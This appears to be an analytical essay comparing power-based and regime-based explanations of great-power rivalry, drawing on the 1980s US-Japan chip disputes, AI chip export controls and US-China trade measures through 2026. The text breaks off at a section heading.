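A common enemy made cooperation between China and the United States attractive, but leaders' choices also affected the timing. Both countries were on bad terms with the Soviet Union for most of the 1960s, yet they did not reconcile until Nixon and Mao decided to try. The 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union gave them a stronger reason, but it did not force Nixon to go to Beijing.

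### Russia and the West after 1991

The Soviet collapse changed Russia's power and its regime at almost the same time. Russia's economy shrank drastically in the 1990s, and the country gave up communism and held competitive elections. Relations with the West improved, as both views predict.

When relations worsened again, Russia's power and its regime had both changed once more. After 1999 high oil prices helped the economy recover, while President Vladimir Putin brought television, regional governments and eventually elections under much tighter control. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A realist can say that a stronger Russia was trying to regain control over its neighbours, but the timing fits equally well with the view that the change of regime was the cause.

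The 1990s are a little more informative. In 1994 President Boris Yeltsin, who had won a competitive election, objected strongly to plans to expand NATO, the Western military alliance, into Eastern Europe. In 1999 his government condemned NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Russia and the West therefore already had some important disputes when Russia was a weak and flawed democracy, but neither side expected a war with the other. This resembles Nathan's forecast that a democratic China would bring much the same disputes but less fear.

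A theory about one power overtaking another doesn't explain Russia's rivalry with the West well, because in 2014 Russia's economy was only about an eighth the size of America's. Russia did have a huge nuclear arsenal and was stronger than most of its neighbours. That may be enough to produce rivalry, but if so, rivalry can arise without a power transition. The West's decision to expand NATO may also have made matters worse. We can't know what would have happened after the 1990s without that decision, so people who emphasise the role of political choices can't prove their case with Russia either.

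Mearsheimer, a realist, also predicted in a 1990 article that Europe would become less stable after the Cold War. J. Patrick Rhamey, a contributor to the 2020 roundtable, cites the article as an example of theorists predicting the opposite of what happened. The war in Ukraine makes this criticism look less decisive than it did in 2020. But it still applies to Western Europe, where Mearsheimer expected security competition to return and Britain, France and Germany have instead remained allies.

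### Studies of larger groups of cases

Mark Haas, a political scientist who studies ideology in foreign policy, argues that leaders of great powers see another state as more threatening the further its political principles are from their own. Two absolute monarchies might therefore trust each other as much as two democracies. BookCurl's summary of his book *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* lists five periods: Europe in the 1790s, the Concert of Europe after 1815, the 1930s, Sino-Soviet relations from 1949 to 1960, and the end of the Cold War.

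Haas found the expected relationship in most cases, whatever the changes in the balance of power, according to The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989*. This is good evidence that ideology has an effect of its own. But five periods are not a statistical sample, and several were times of revolution or ideological upheaval, when we would expect ideology to matter most. His study of China and the Soviet Union also stops in 1960, before their border war and China's opening to the United States.

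Work on the democratic peace uses far more data. Researchers typically take every pair of states in every year, score how democratic each state is, and check which pairs fought. Democratic pairs fight much less often. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) found that a hidden cause could produce this pattern by itself only if it were 47 times more common among democratic pairs than among other pairs.

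The result depends on the period, though. In *Polities and Peace* (1995), Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found that before 1914, pairs of democracies and other pairs of states had no statistically significant difference in their risk of war, and that democracies had more minor military disputes with each other than other pairs did. The peace between democracies was clearest after 1945, when most of them shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. Also, most pairs in these data are not pairs of great powers.

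Studies of power transitions have fewer cases. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest states went to war with each other only when one was overtaking another, and then only about half the time. Levy accepts Steve Chan's criticism that other great-power wars broke out without a transition. He also agrees that two of the wars in the study, the Franco-Prussian and the Russo-Japanese, had little to do with who led the world. Rhamey answers that later research has consistently confirmed the basic claim that war is more likely between states of roughly equal power.

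Researchers in this tradition treat a challenger as roughly equal once it has 80 per cent of the leading state's power. They disagree about whether the danger is greatest before or after the challenger overtakes the leader. This makes the theory hard to apply to China, whose economy is still below 80 per cent of America's at market exchange rates but already larger at purchasing power parity. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure a challenger's dissatisfaction with the existing order, and often leave it out of their tests.

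Others doubt that overtaking is the main danger. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Michael Beckley argues that rising states tend to turn aggressive when their growth stalls and they no longer expect to catch up. If so, China's slowdown could make the rivalry worse. Richard Ned Lebow built a data set of wars since 1648 and found no support for power transition theory. In his data, rising and leading powers went to war for rank and prestige far more often than for security. But identifying a government's motive takes a lot of judgement, and a government that fights for rank may also believe that rank will keep it safe.

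### How much so few cases can prove

Even if we accept all of Allison's coding, 12 wars in 16 cases are consistent with an underlying rate of war from about 48 to 93 per cent. If anything, this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent, but Germany appears in four of them and the Second World War grew partly out of the First. Nuclear weapons have since made a great-power war far more destructive. Several transitions since 1945 have passed without such a war, and the two Cold War rivals eventually negotiated limits on their weapons.

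The case of Britain and the United States is enough to reject the strict claim of inevitability. The weaker claim, that large shifts of power tend to create rivalry, is still plausible, but we don't know how strong the tendency is, and Allison's list was not designed to measure it. To do that, someone would have to list rising powers without first checking whether they had a rival, and then record how relations developed.

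The cases also don't show that we can ignore the type of regime. Power explains the American opening to China and the Soviet refusal to share the bomb well, but it explains Mao's break with Moscow and the long peace among Western European democracies less well. No democracy as large as China has approached the United States in power, so none of these cases directly tests Mearsheimer's claim about a democratic China.

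## Technology disputes among democracies

Japan in the 1980s was the closest thing to a democratic China that the United States has faced. It held free elections and had a defence treaty with the United States, but its companies were overtaking American ones in computer chips. If power alone drives technology rivalry, the United States should have treated Japan then much as it treats China now.

The United States had withheld technology from democracies before. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. In the mid-1960s Washington refused to let France's atomic energy commission buy the most powerful American computer, because France could have used it to design a hydrogen bomb. France tested one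 in 1968 anyway. Both cases fit the power view well, but they involved nuclear weapons, so they are weaker evidence about technology that companies sell mostly for civilian use, such as chips in the 1980s.

### Japan's rise in memory chips

The dispute with Japan began over DRAMs (dynamic random-access memory chips), which hold the data a computer is working on. One company's DRAMs are almost interchangeable with another's, so a maker with lower prices or fewer defects can win customers quickly. Between 1978 and 1986, American companies' share of the world market fell from 70 per cent to 20 per cent, while Japan's rose from under 30 per cent to 75 per cent. These figures come from *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996), a history by an economist who worked at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987.

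At the end of the 1970s, American companies had more than twice the market share of Japanese companies in chips of all kinds. By the middle of 1985, each side had about 45 per cent. In 1989 Japan led by 51 per cent to 35, according to US advisory committee figures quoted by the Heritage Foundation.

American chip makers blamed their troubles on unfair trade. They accused Japanese companies of *dumping*, which here meant selling chips for less than they cost to make, while foreign chips struggled to find buyers in Japan. The Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987) also reports that American companies had neglected quality and efficiency, while Japanese conglomerates improved on American technology, borrowed more cheaply and could bear losses for longer.

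Economists in the Reagan administration doubted the complaint. They pointed out that American companies had about the same share of the Japanese market as Japanese companies had of the American one. The US government also spent ten times as much as Japan's on chip research in 1986, though mostly for defence. But the American chip industry was in serious trouble by then. In 1985 it lost more than 40,000 jobs, and its five largest companies lost $343 million after making $1.3 billion in profits the year before.

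### The 1986 agreement and the 1987 tariffs

In June 1985 the chip makers' lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked the US government to act under a law that allows tariffs against countries that treat American exports unfairly. The Commerce Department then opened a dumping case without waiting for a company to file one. By the spring of 1986 Japanese companies faced duties of up to 188 per cent on some memory chips. Japan accepted most of the American demands on 30 July 1986.

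Under the agreement, Japan would stop its companies from selling chips too cheaply in the United States and would monitor their prices in other countries. The US Commerce Department would set a minimum American price for each company. Japan would also encourage its manufacturers to buy more foreign chips. A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would rise from 8.5 per cent to slightly more than 20 per cent within five years, and the Japanese government's view that this "can be realized". The US government later treated the letter as a promise, which Japan denied having made.

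Japan's trade ministry had no legal power to make companies charge more, so it pressed them to produce less. Cheap memory chips still reached buyers through other Asian countries. Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States, where a full car boot could save a company more than $40,000. Although Japan was an American ally, in March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured salesmen from the Japanese company Oki into selling chips below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to the Japanese.

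On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. It was the first time since the Second World War that the United States had retaliated against Japan in this way. He said he had chosen goods that Americans could easily buy elsewhere (Reagan Library, 1987).

The tariffs caused a great stir, but they covered less than half of 1 per cent of what Japan sold to the United States that year. Eight days after imposing them, Reagan said in his *Radio Address to the Nation on Free Trade* (1987) that relations with "our good friend Japan" were excellent overall. By November he had removed the $135 million of tariffs that concerned dumping. The other $165 million stayed in place until the two governments signed a new agreement in 1991.

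### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

Fairchild Semiconductor helped create Silicon Valley, but by 1986 it was losing money. In October its French-controlled owner, Schlumberger, agreed to sell 80 per cent of it to the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu for about $200 million. Fairchild's managers had asked Fujitsu to bid.

The offer split the American government. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, thought Japanese companies had weakened the American industry through unfair trade and were now buying what was left of it. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, feared that the United States could end up with no chip industry at all. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes, relied on supercomputers made by the American company Cray, which bought essential chips from both Fairchild and Fujitsu. Fujitsu also made supercomputers, so the agency worried that Fujitsu might keep the best chips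 for itself after the purchase.

The State Department, the Treasury, most of the administration's economists and another part of the Pentagon were on the other side. Richard Armitage, a senior defence official, was negotiating for Japanese help with Reagan's missile defence programme and argued that Fujitsu's technology would benefit the American armed forces. The review committee had no power to block the sale and sent the question to the cabinet without a recommendation. Fujitsu withdrew on 16 March 1987, blaming political opposition. An American company, National Semiconductor, then bought Fairchild for $122 million, and officials cleared that sale within about a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*.

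Nobody in Washington had opposed Schlumberger's purchase of Fairchild in 1979. France and Japan were both democracies and allies, so neither regime nor alliance explains why only Fujitsu met opposition. France was the greater military power and had nuclear weapons, but only Japan could overtake the United States in chips. The comparison supports a narrower version of the power view, in which a government fears any country that might surpass it in an important technology, even a friend. Some officials attributed the campaign against Fujitsu to hostility toward Japan, and one called it "sheer Japan bashing".

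The episode led Congress to pass the Exon-Florio amendment in 1988, which lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security (Navarro, Ramirez and Ryan, *Fairchild and Fujitsu Confront National Security*). President George H. W. Bush first used this power in 1990, against a Chinese state company. In January 2025 President Biden used it to stop Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. Trump approved the sale five months later on terms that gave the US government a say in the company. Japan had been an American ally for more than 70 years by then, so an alliance does not protect a country from this kind of treatment, though it may make the treatment easier to reverse.

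### What Washington did not do to Japan

America's earlier policy towards Japan resembles its present policy towards China in some ways. Washington imposed tariffs, opposed a takeover and subsidised its own industry. From 1988 the Defense Department gave $100 million a year for five years to Sematech, a group of American chip companies that worked together on manufacturing methods and at first admitted no foreign members.

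On chip sales, though, American policy toward China is almost the opposite of its earlier policy toward Japan. In the 1980s the United States punished Japan for buying too few American chips, whereas it now stops China from buying the best ones. Nobody in charge of American policy in the 1980s proposed slowing Japan down by cutting off its supply of American technology.

The United States was less generous with military technology. In 1988 the United States and Japan agreed to jointly develop the FSX fighter aircraft. Members of Congress objected that Japan would use American know-how to build a competing aircraft industry. In 1989 the Bush administration reopened the agreement and restricted Japan's access to important flight-control software. Congress later banned exports of the F-22 fighter to all countries, including Japan, which wanted it. So the United States holds back technology from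 democratic allies, but mostly technology for weapons. If officials come to think of advanced AI as a weapon, an ally should expect less access to it than Japan had to American chips.

The United States was much gentler with Japan than it is with China, even though Japan was ahead of it in memory chips in 1986 and China is still behind in the chips it needs for AI. Someone who thinks regimes matter would expect this, since Japan was a democracy. A realist, who thinks rivalry comes from power, has trouble explaining it by technology alone, but can argue that Washington also compared military strength. China has a large army and nuclear weapons, while Japan depended on American forces for its defence.

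Lobbying explains many details that neither power nor regime type can. The 1986 agreement was a poor way to weaken Japan. Output cuts and minimum prices raised the price of DRAMs, and Japanese companies sold most of the world's DRAMs. Irwin cites estimates that they made about $1.2 billion in profit on a single generation of chips in 1988. High prices also helped Samsung and other South Korean companies enter the market. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) concludes that the minimum prices harmed American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because they did not apply inside Japan. Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their American competitors could.

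The main American winners were Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho. American computer makers lost, but they were slow to organise. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed their own lobby, and the 1991 agreement dropped the minimum prices. This fits Jack Snyder's account of how well-organised groups shape policy.

South Korea's experience supports the same conclusion. In 1992, when nobody feared that South Korea would overtake the United States in power, Micron accused Korean companies of dumping. Korea offered an agreement much like Japan's, with promises to buy more American chips. The Clinton administration had said it wanted such agreements, but Micron preferred the tariffs, and the administration let the offer drop.

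### Why the dispute never became a military rivalry

One explanation is that Japan stagnated before it became a threat. Its economy was about 45 per cent as large as America's at market exchange rates when the two countries signed the 1986 agreement. That ratio peaked at about 73 per cent in 1995 and then fell for most of the next three decades. China's economy is now about 65 per cent as large as America's, so by this measure Japan came closer to overtaking the United States than China is today.

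That comparison overstates the size of Japan's economy. The yen was very strong in 1995, and at purchasing power parity Japan's economy was only about 40 per cent as large as America's. China's is about a third larger than America's by the same method. Japan also had fewer than half as many people as the United States, so its people would have had to earn more than twice as much as Americans for its economy to match America's. Chinese people need to earn only about a quarter as much as Americans. A realist who thinks population matters would not have expected Japan to dominate Asia.

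Stagnation does not explain the timing well, however. The dispute was most bitter in 1986 and 1987, when Japan's economy was only about half as large as America's. By 1991 it was almost 60 per cent as large and Japanese companies still led in chips, yet the two governments negotiated the second agreement fairly calmly. Irwin writes that both sides had got used to the arrangement. Their chip industries were also talking to each other far more than before. The foreign share of Japan's market reached 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992, just in time for the new deadline, partly because the Japanese economy was weak. So stagnation helped to settle the dispute over the target, but hostility had already eased by then.

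The alliance is a better explanation. The United States had promised to defend Japan and kept around 50,000 troops there, while Japan spent only about 1 per cent of its output on its armed forces and had no nuclear weapons. A Japanese government could quarrel with Washington over chips but could hardly risk losing American protection while Soviet forces were nearby. Washington also needed Japan, which restrained American policy. In early 1985 American officials had wide support for a plan to demand that Japan import set quantities of manufactured goods, but it failed after the secretaries of state and defence reminded Reagan of America's larger interests in Japan.

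The collapse of the Soviet Union might then have tested how far the alliance depended on a common enemy. The leaked Pentagon report of 1992 named Japan as a possible future challenger. The next year Kenneth Waltz predicted that Japan would probably acquire nuclear weapons. Japan did not, and the alliance survived several years in which neither country had an urgent enemy in Asia. Fear of North Korea, and later of China, then gave them a new reason to keep it.

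Shared democracy may explain why the alliance lasted through those years. Japan could leave its defence to the United States because it did not expect Washington to use that power to overthrow its government, and Washington saw no danger in a richer Japan. But American troops were already in Japan when it became a democracy and had helped write its constitution, so we cannot tell how a democratic Japan that defended itself would have got on with the United States.

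That is also why the case is only weak evidence about a democratic China, which would have nuclear weapons and no American bases. The United States would have less influence over it than over Japan, and more reason to watch its armed forces. India may be a better guide in future, since it is a very large democracy with nuclear weapons and no defence treaty with the United States, but its economy is still far too small to test the theory.

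### Rationing AI chips among friends

In January 2025, in the last week of President Biden's term, the US government published a rule that divided the world into three groups for the sale of advanced AI chips. Companies from the United States and 18 partners could buy chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country had a limit on how many chips it could receive.

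The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. For a country in the middle group, the basic limit up to 2027 equalled about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Governments could raise the limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and small orders did not count towards it.

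The top group contained only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, as Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) noted. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) lists the whole group: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states were in the middle group, although all are democracies and members of NATO. The middle group also included Switzerland, Israel and India.

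None of the three views explains this list completely. Every partner in the top group was a democracy, so regime type seems to have mattered. But Portugal, a democracy and a founding member of NATO, was left out, so neither democracy nor alliance was enough, and neutral Ireland got in without an alliance. Power explains the list even less well. If Washington wanted to hold back possible rivals, it should have limited Germany, Japan and France before Latvia. India's limit looks like what an offensive realist would recommend, but India shared it with well over 100 countries, most of which could never rival the United States.

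Officials seem to have asked mainly whether chips might end up in China. Clifford Chance describes the top group as countries that protect technology strongly and whose security interests align with America's. On this reading, Washington limited Portugal's purchases because of the US rivalry with China, not because of Portugal's own power.

The limits never took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". No country's power or regime had changed in the four months since the rule was issued, but a new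 American president had taken office. Both administrations wanted to keep the best chips from China, but they disagreed about how much to burden other countries and American companies to do so.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US government went further than it had with any of these chip rules by ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order came in an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. The licence requirement covered any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

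Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a ban on access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, and mentions no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but under the terms Anthropic describes, the institute's British staff lost access. Anthropic had to switch the models off for Americans too, to be sure of complying.

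The order seems to support the power view, since the United States withheld its most capable technology from every democracy at once, but the government's reason for it weakens that evidence. By Anthropic's account, the government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards and could use it to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could also find them. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its account of the government's motive is plausible.

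If that was the motive, officials wanted to stop a dangerous product quickly and used a law that happens to apply only to foreigners. Fear of British or Japanese power need not have played any part. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Mayer Brown reports that the government also authorised release to specific trusted partners. An order meant to preserve America's lead over its allies would probably have lasted longer than 18 days.

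The order still gives allies reason to worry, because a hospital in Germany or a bank in Japan that relied on one of these models lost it overnight through a decision its government had no say in. Allies may respond by building more of their own AI, as France built up its own computer industry after the American refusals of the 1960s. The United States could then turn allies into competitors, though it had not feared them as competitors before. The November 2026 rule on remote access was better targeted, since it applied to countries under an arms embargo.

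### How other Western states treat China

Most of America's allies are too far from China to fear an invasion and too small to compete with it for leadership. If they still restrict technology trade with China, they must have another reason, such as dislike of its government, fear for their own industries or pressure from Washington.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. In 2019 its licence to ship one to China's largest chipmaker expired, and the Dutch government did not renew it after months of American lobbying. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In January 2023 the Biden administration reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, and that September the Dutch began requiring export licences for the better models of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. Dutch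 ministers gave their own reasons, including the risk that China would use the chips in advanced weapons.

American pressure best explains the timing of the Dutch export restrictions. American demands changed in 2019 and 2023, while China's regime stayed the same. The United States also had leverage, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from a factory in San Diego, and it claims legal control over some foreign products made with such parts. The Dutch seem to have restricted little more than they had to. ASML still earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024, mostly from older machines.

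The Dutch action against Nexperia is harder to attribute. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. The state did not take ownership, though people often call this a seizure. A Dutch court separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

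Karremans said he feared that Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe, and he denied acting for the Americans. But Wingtech was already on a US trade blacklist, and the day before the Dutch order, the United States extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempt. The Dutch government may have had good reasons of its own to act, but chosen the timing because of the American rule.

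China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which finished about 70 per cent of its chips. Carmakers in several countries warned that they would have to stop production. China could stop car factories across Europe by withholding some of the cheapest chips on the market, so it had no need to threaten the Netherlands militarily. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November after talks with Beijing. The dispute inside Nexperia continued, and in February 2026 the Dutch court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

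The European Union has called China a partner, a competitor and a "systemic rival" since 2019, and has sometimes put values ahead of trade in its policy. In March 2021 it imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Beijing retaliated with sanctions on several members of the European Parliament, and the Parliament refused to consider a major investment agreement with China while those sanctions remained. The Biden administration had disliked the agreement, but the Parliament froze it because of the sanctions on its members.

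Economic fear has been the stronger motive in other decisions. In October 2024 the EU added tariffs of up to 35.3 per cent on Chinese electric cars because it judged that subsidies made them unfairly cheap. Germany voted against the tariffs because its carmakers sell many cars in China and feared retaliation. The dispute was more like America's quarrel with Japan than America's current one with China, because the EU did not try to stop China from making better cars. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that could force telecoms companies to remove equipment from "high-risk suppliers", which would probably include the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The concern in this case is spying and sabotage, and China's type of government matters because Chinese law can oblige companies to help the state's intelligence services.

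Britain provides the clearest example of American pressure. In January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of its new mobile networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. In July Britain reversed its decision and ordered the removal of Huawei's equipment by the end of 2027. The official reason, given by its security officials, was that the American restrictions had made Huawei's future products harder to trust. In the meantime, China had also imposed a harsh security law on Hong Kong, which strengthened opposition to Huawei in Parliament.

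Britain has since tried to improve relations with China. In January 2026 it approved a large new Chinese embassy in London, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer made the first visit to Beijing by a British leader in eight years. China agreed to lower tariffs on whisky and to allow British visitors in without visas. Trump called it "very dangerous" for Britain to do business with China. In the same month Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China.

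China was no more democratic in January 2026 than it had been when these countries were taking a harder line, and it was no weaker. But the United States had raised tariffs on its allies and was threatening several of them with more over Greenland, which gave them a new reason to want other trading partners. If dislike of one-party rule determined their policy, American behaviour should not have made this much difference. Still, Starmer and his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, were more willing to trade in whisky and cars than in anything that could affect their security. Neither offered China sensitive technology, and Britain kept its ban on Huawei.

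## US and Chinese controls on chips, minerals and models since 2018

The first Trump administration began its trade war with China over economic complaints that hardly involved AI. In July 2018 it put a 25 per cent tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods, after an official investigation concluded that China stole trade secrets and pressured foreign companies to hand over technology. By the end of September its tariffs covered $250 billion of goods, and China had put retaliatory tariffs on most of its imports from the United States.

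In April 2018 the Commerce Department imposed the first big restriction of this period on a Chinese technology company. It banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, because ZTE had broken a settlement over sales that violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it had halted most of its business. Xi asked Trump for help, and in July the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

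Huawei, a much larger company, got no such reprieve. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. A week later Trump called Huawei very dangerous but said a trade deal might include it, though none did. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made with American tools. Huawei lost its main chip supplier, a Taiwanese company, and its revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021.

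### The chip rules

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The new aim gave it a reason to slow its rivals down as well as improving its own technology, whereas under the old one it could sell older chips as its new ones improved.

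The Commerce Department published the first rules on AI chips three weeks later, on 7 October. Washington had therefore made AI chips central to the rivalry before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

The rules rely on a score for processing power, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992. In 2022 a chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials would normally refuse the licence. The rules included connection speed because slow connections waste much of the power of chips that work together.

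The department also restricted exports of the machines China needed to make its own advanced chips, including processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and below. Americans needed permission to help Chinese factories make such chips.

Nvidia redesigned its products to stay just below each limit, and the department kept rewriting the limits.

| Date | Rule for China | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
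|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for a score of 4,800 or more combined with fast connections | Stopped the A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold them as the A800 and H800. |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer matters. Lower-scoring chips also need a licence if they pack enough power into a small area. | Stopped the A800 and H800. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores 2,368. |
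| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 and chips with similarly fast memory or connections | Stopped the H20 until that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for scores below 21,000 with memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Let Nvidia apply to sell the H200, which scores about 15,800, but not its newer Blackwell chips |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a combined score above 12 million | Limits renting of chips that Chinese companies cannot buy |

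The first limit left a large gap because Nvidia could still sell H800 chips to China until the 2023 revision. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. That month the US Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

### China's hold on minerals

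China began to use its own export controls in earnest in 2023. From that August, exporters needed a licence to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics, and China later added graphite and antimony. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip rules, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Caras y Caretas, *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto*, 2026). China produces 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates quoted by The Straits Times, so the ban gave it much more leverage over buyers of gallium than over buyers of antimony.

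Rare earths gave China even more leverage. These 17 metals go into the strong magnets found in electric motors, drones and missiles. Several countries mine them, but China refines 91 per cent of them and makes 94 per cent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within a week, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 per cent.

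Negotiators in Geneva agreed in May to lower these tariffs for 90 days, but few Chinese magnets arrived. Ford ran short of them and closed a Chicago car factory for a week. Washington accused China of delaying the licences and restricted sales of chip-design software to Chinese companies. After more talks in London in June, China approved more exports, and Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July. Leonard, Wingrove and Dlouhy report in *Trump extends China truce for 90 days, averting tariff hike* that magnet shipments to the United States rose from 46 tons in May to 353 in June.

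A similar but larger exchange followed that autumn. At the end of September the Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its controls to half-owned companies and affected Nexperia. On 9 October China announced that exports of five more rare earths would require licences. It also claimed control over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A factory in Germany could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to an American customer. China was copying the method Washington had used against Huawei in 2020.

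Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff before he and Xi agreed on the Busan truce, under which China suspended its October export controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. Lowenkron (2025) reports in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies* that the United States also halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to fentanyl, while China agreed to buy American soybeans and drop investigations of American chip companies.

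China kept the licensing system it had set up in April 2025, but promised general licences that would let approved exporters ship repeatedly. By December it had nearly confirmed that it was issuing them, according to Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce*. Infocom (2026) reported that the two governments were still discussing American shortages of rare earths in September 2026.

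### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government banned Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and the company expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and that the sales were part of the deal over magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and were discouraging companies from buying it.

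In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department published the conditions in January. Sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Each chip had to pass through the United States for independent testing, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff on it.

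Some officials seem to have thought that the chip ban was helping Huawei. If Chinese developers could buy a good but older American chip, they would have less reason to switch to Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a shift in Washington from refusing sales outright to "managed access", which still barred sales of the best chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to allow the sales.

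Beijing was much less eager. In January 2026 Chinese officials told large companies that they could prepare orders for Nvidia's H200 chips, but by May officials were advising them not to buy, although Washington had cleared ten companies to purchase up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* suggests that China may have wanted its companies to use domestic chips and may have worried that the H200s could be tampered with while passing through the United States.

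By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, but did not explain why. Its sales of these and related chips there had been $2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

### A truce extended two months at a time

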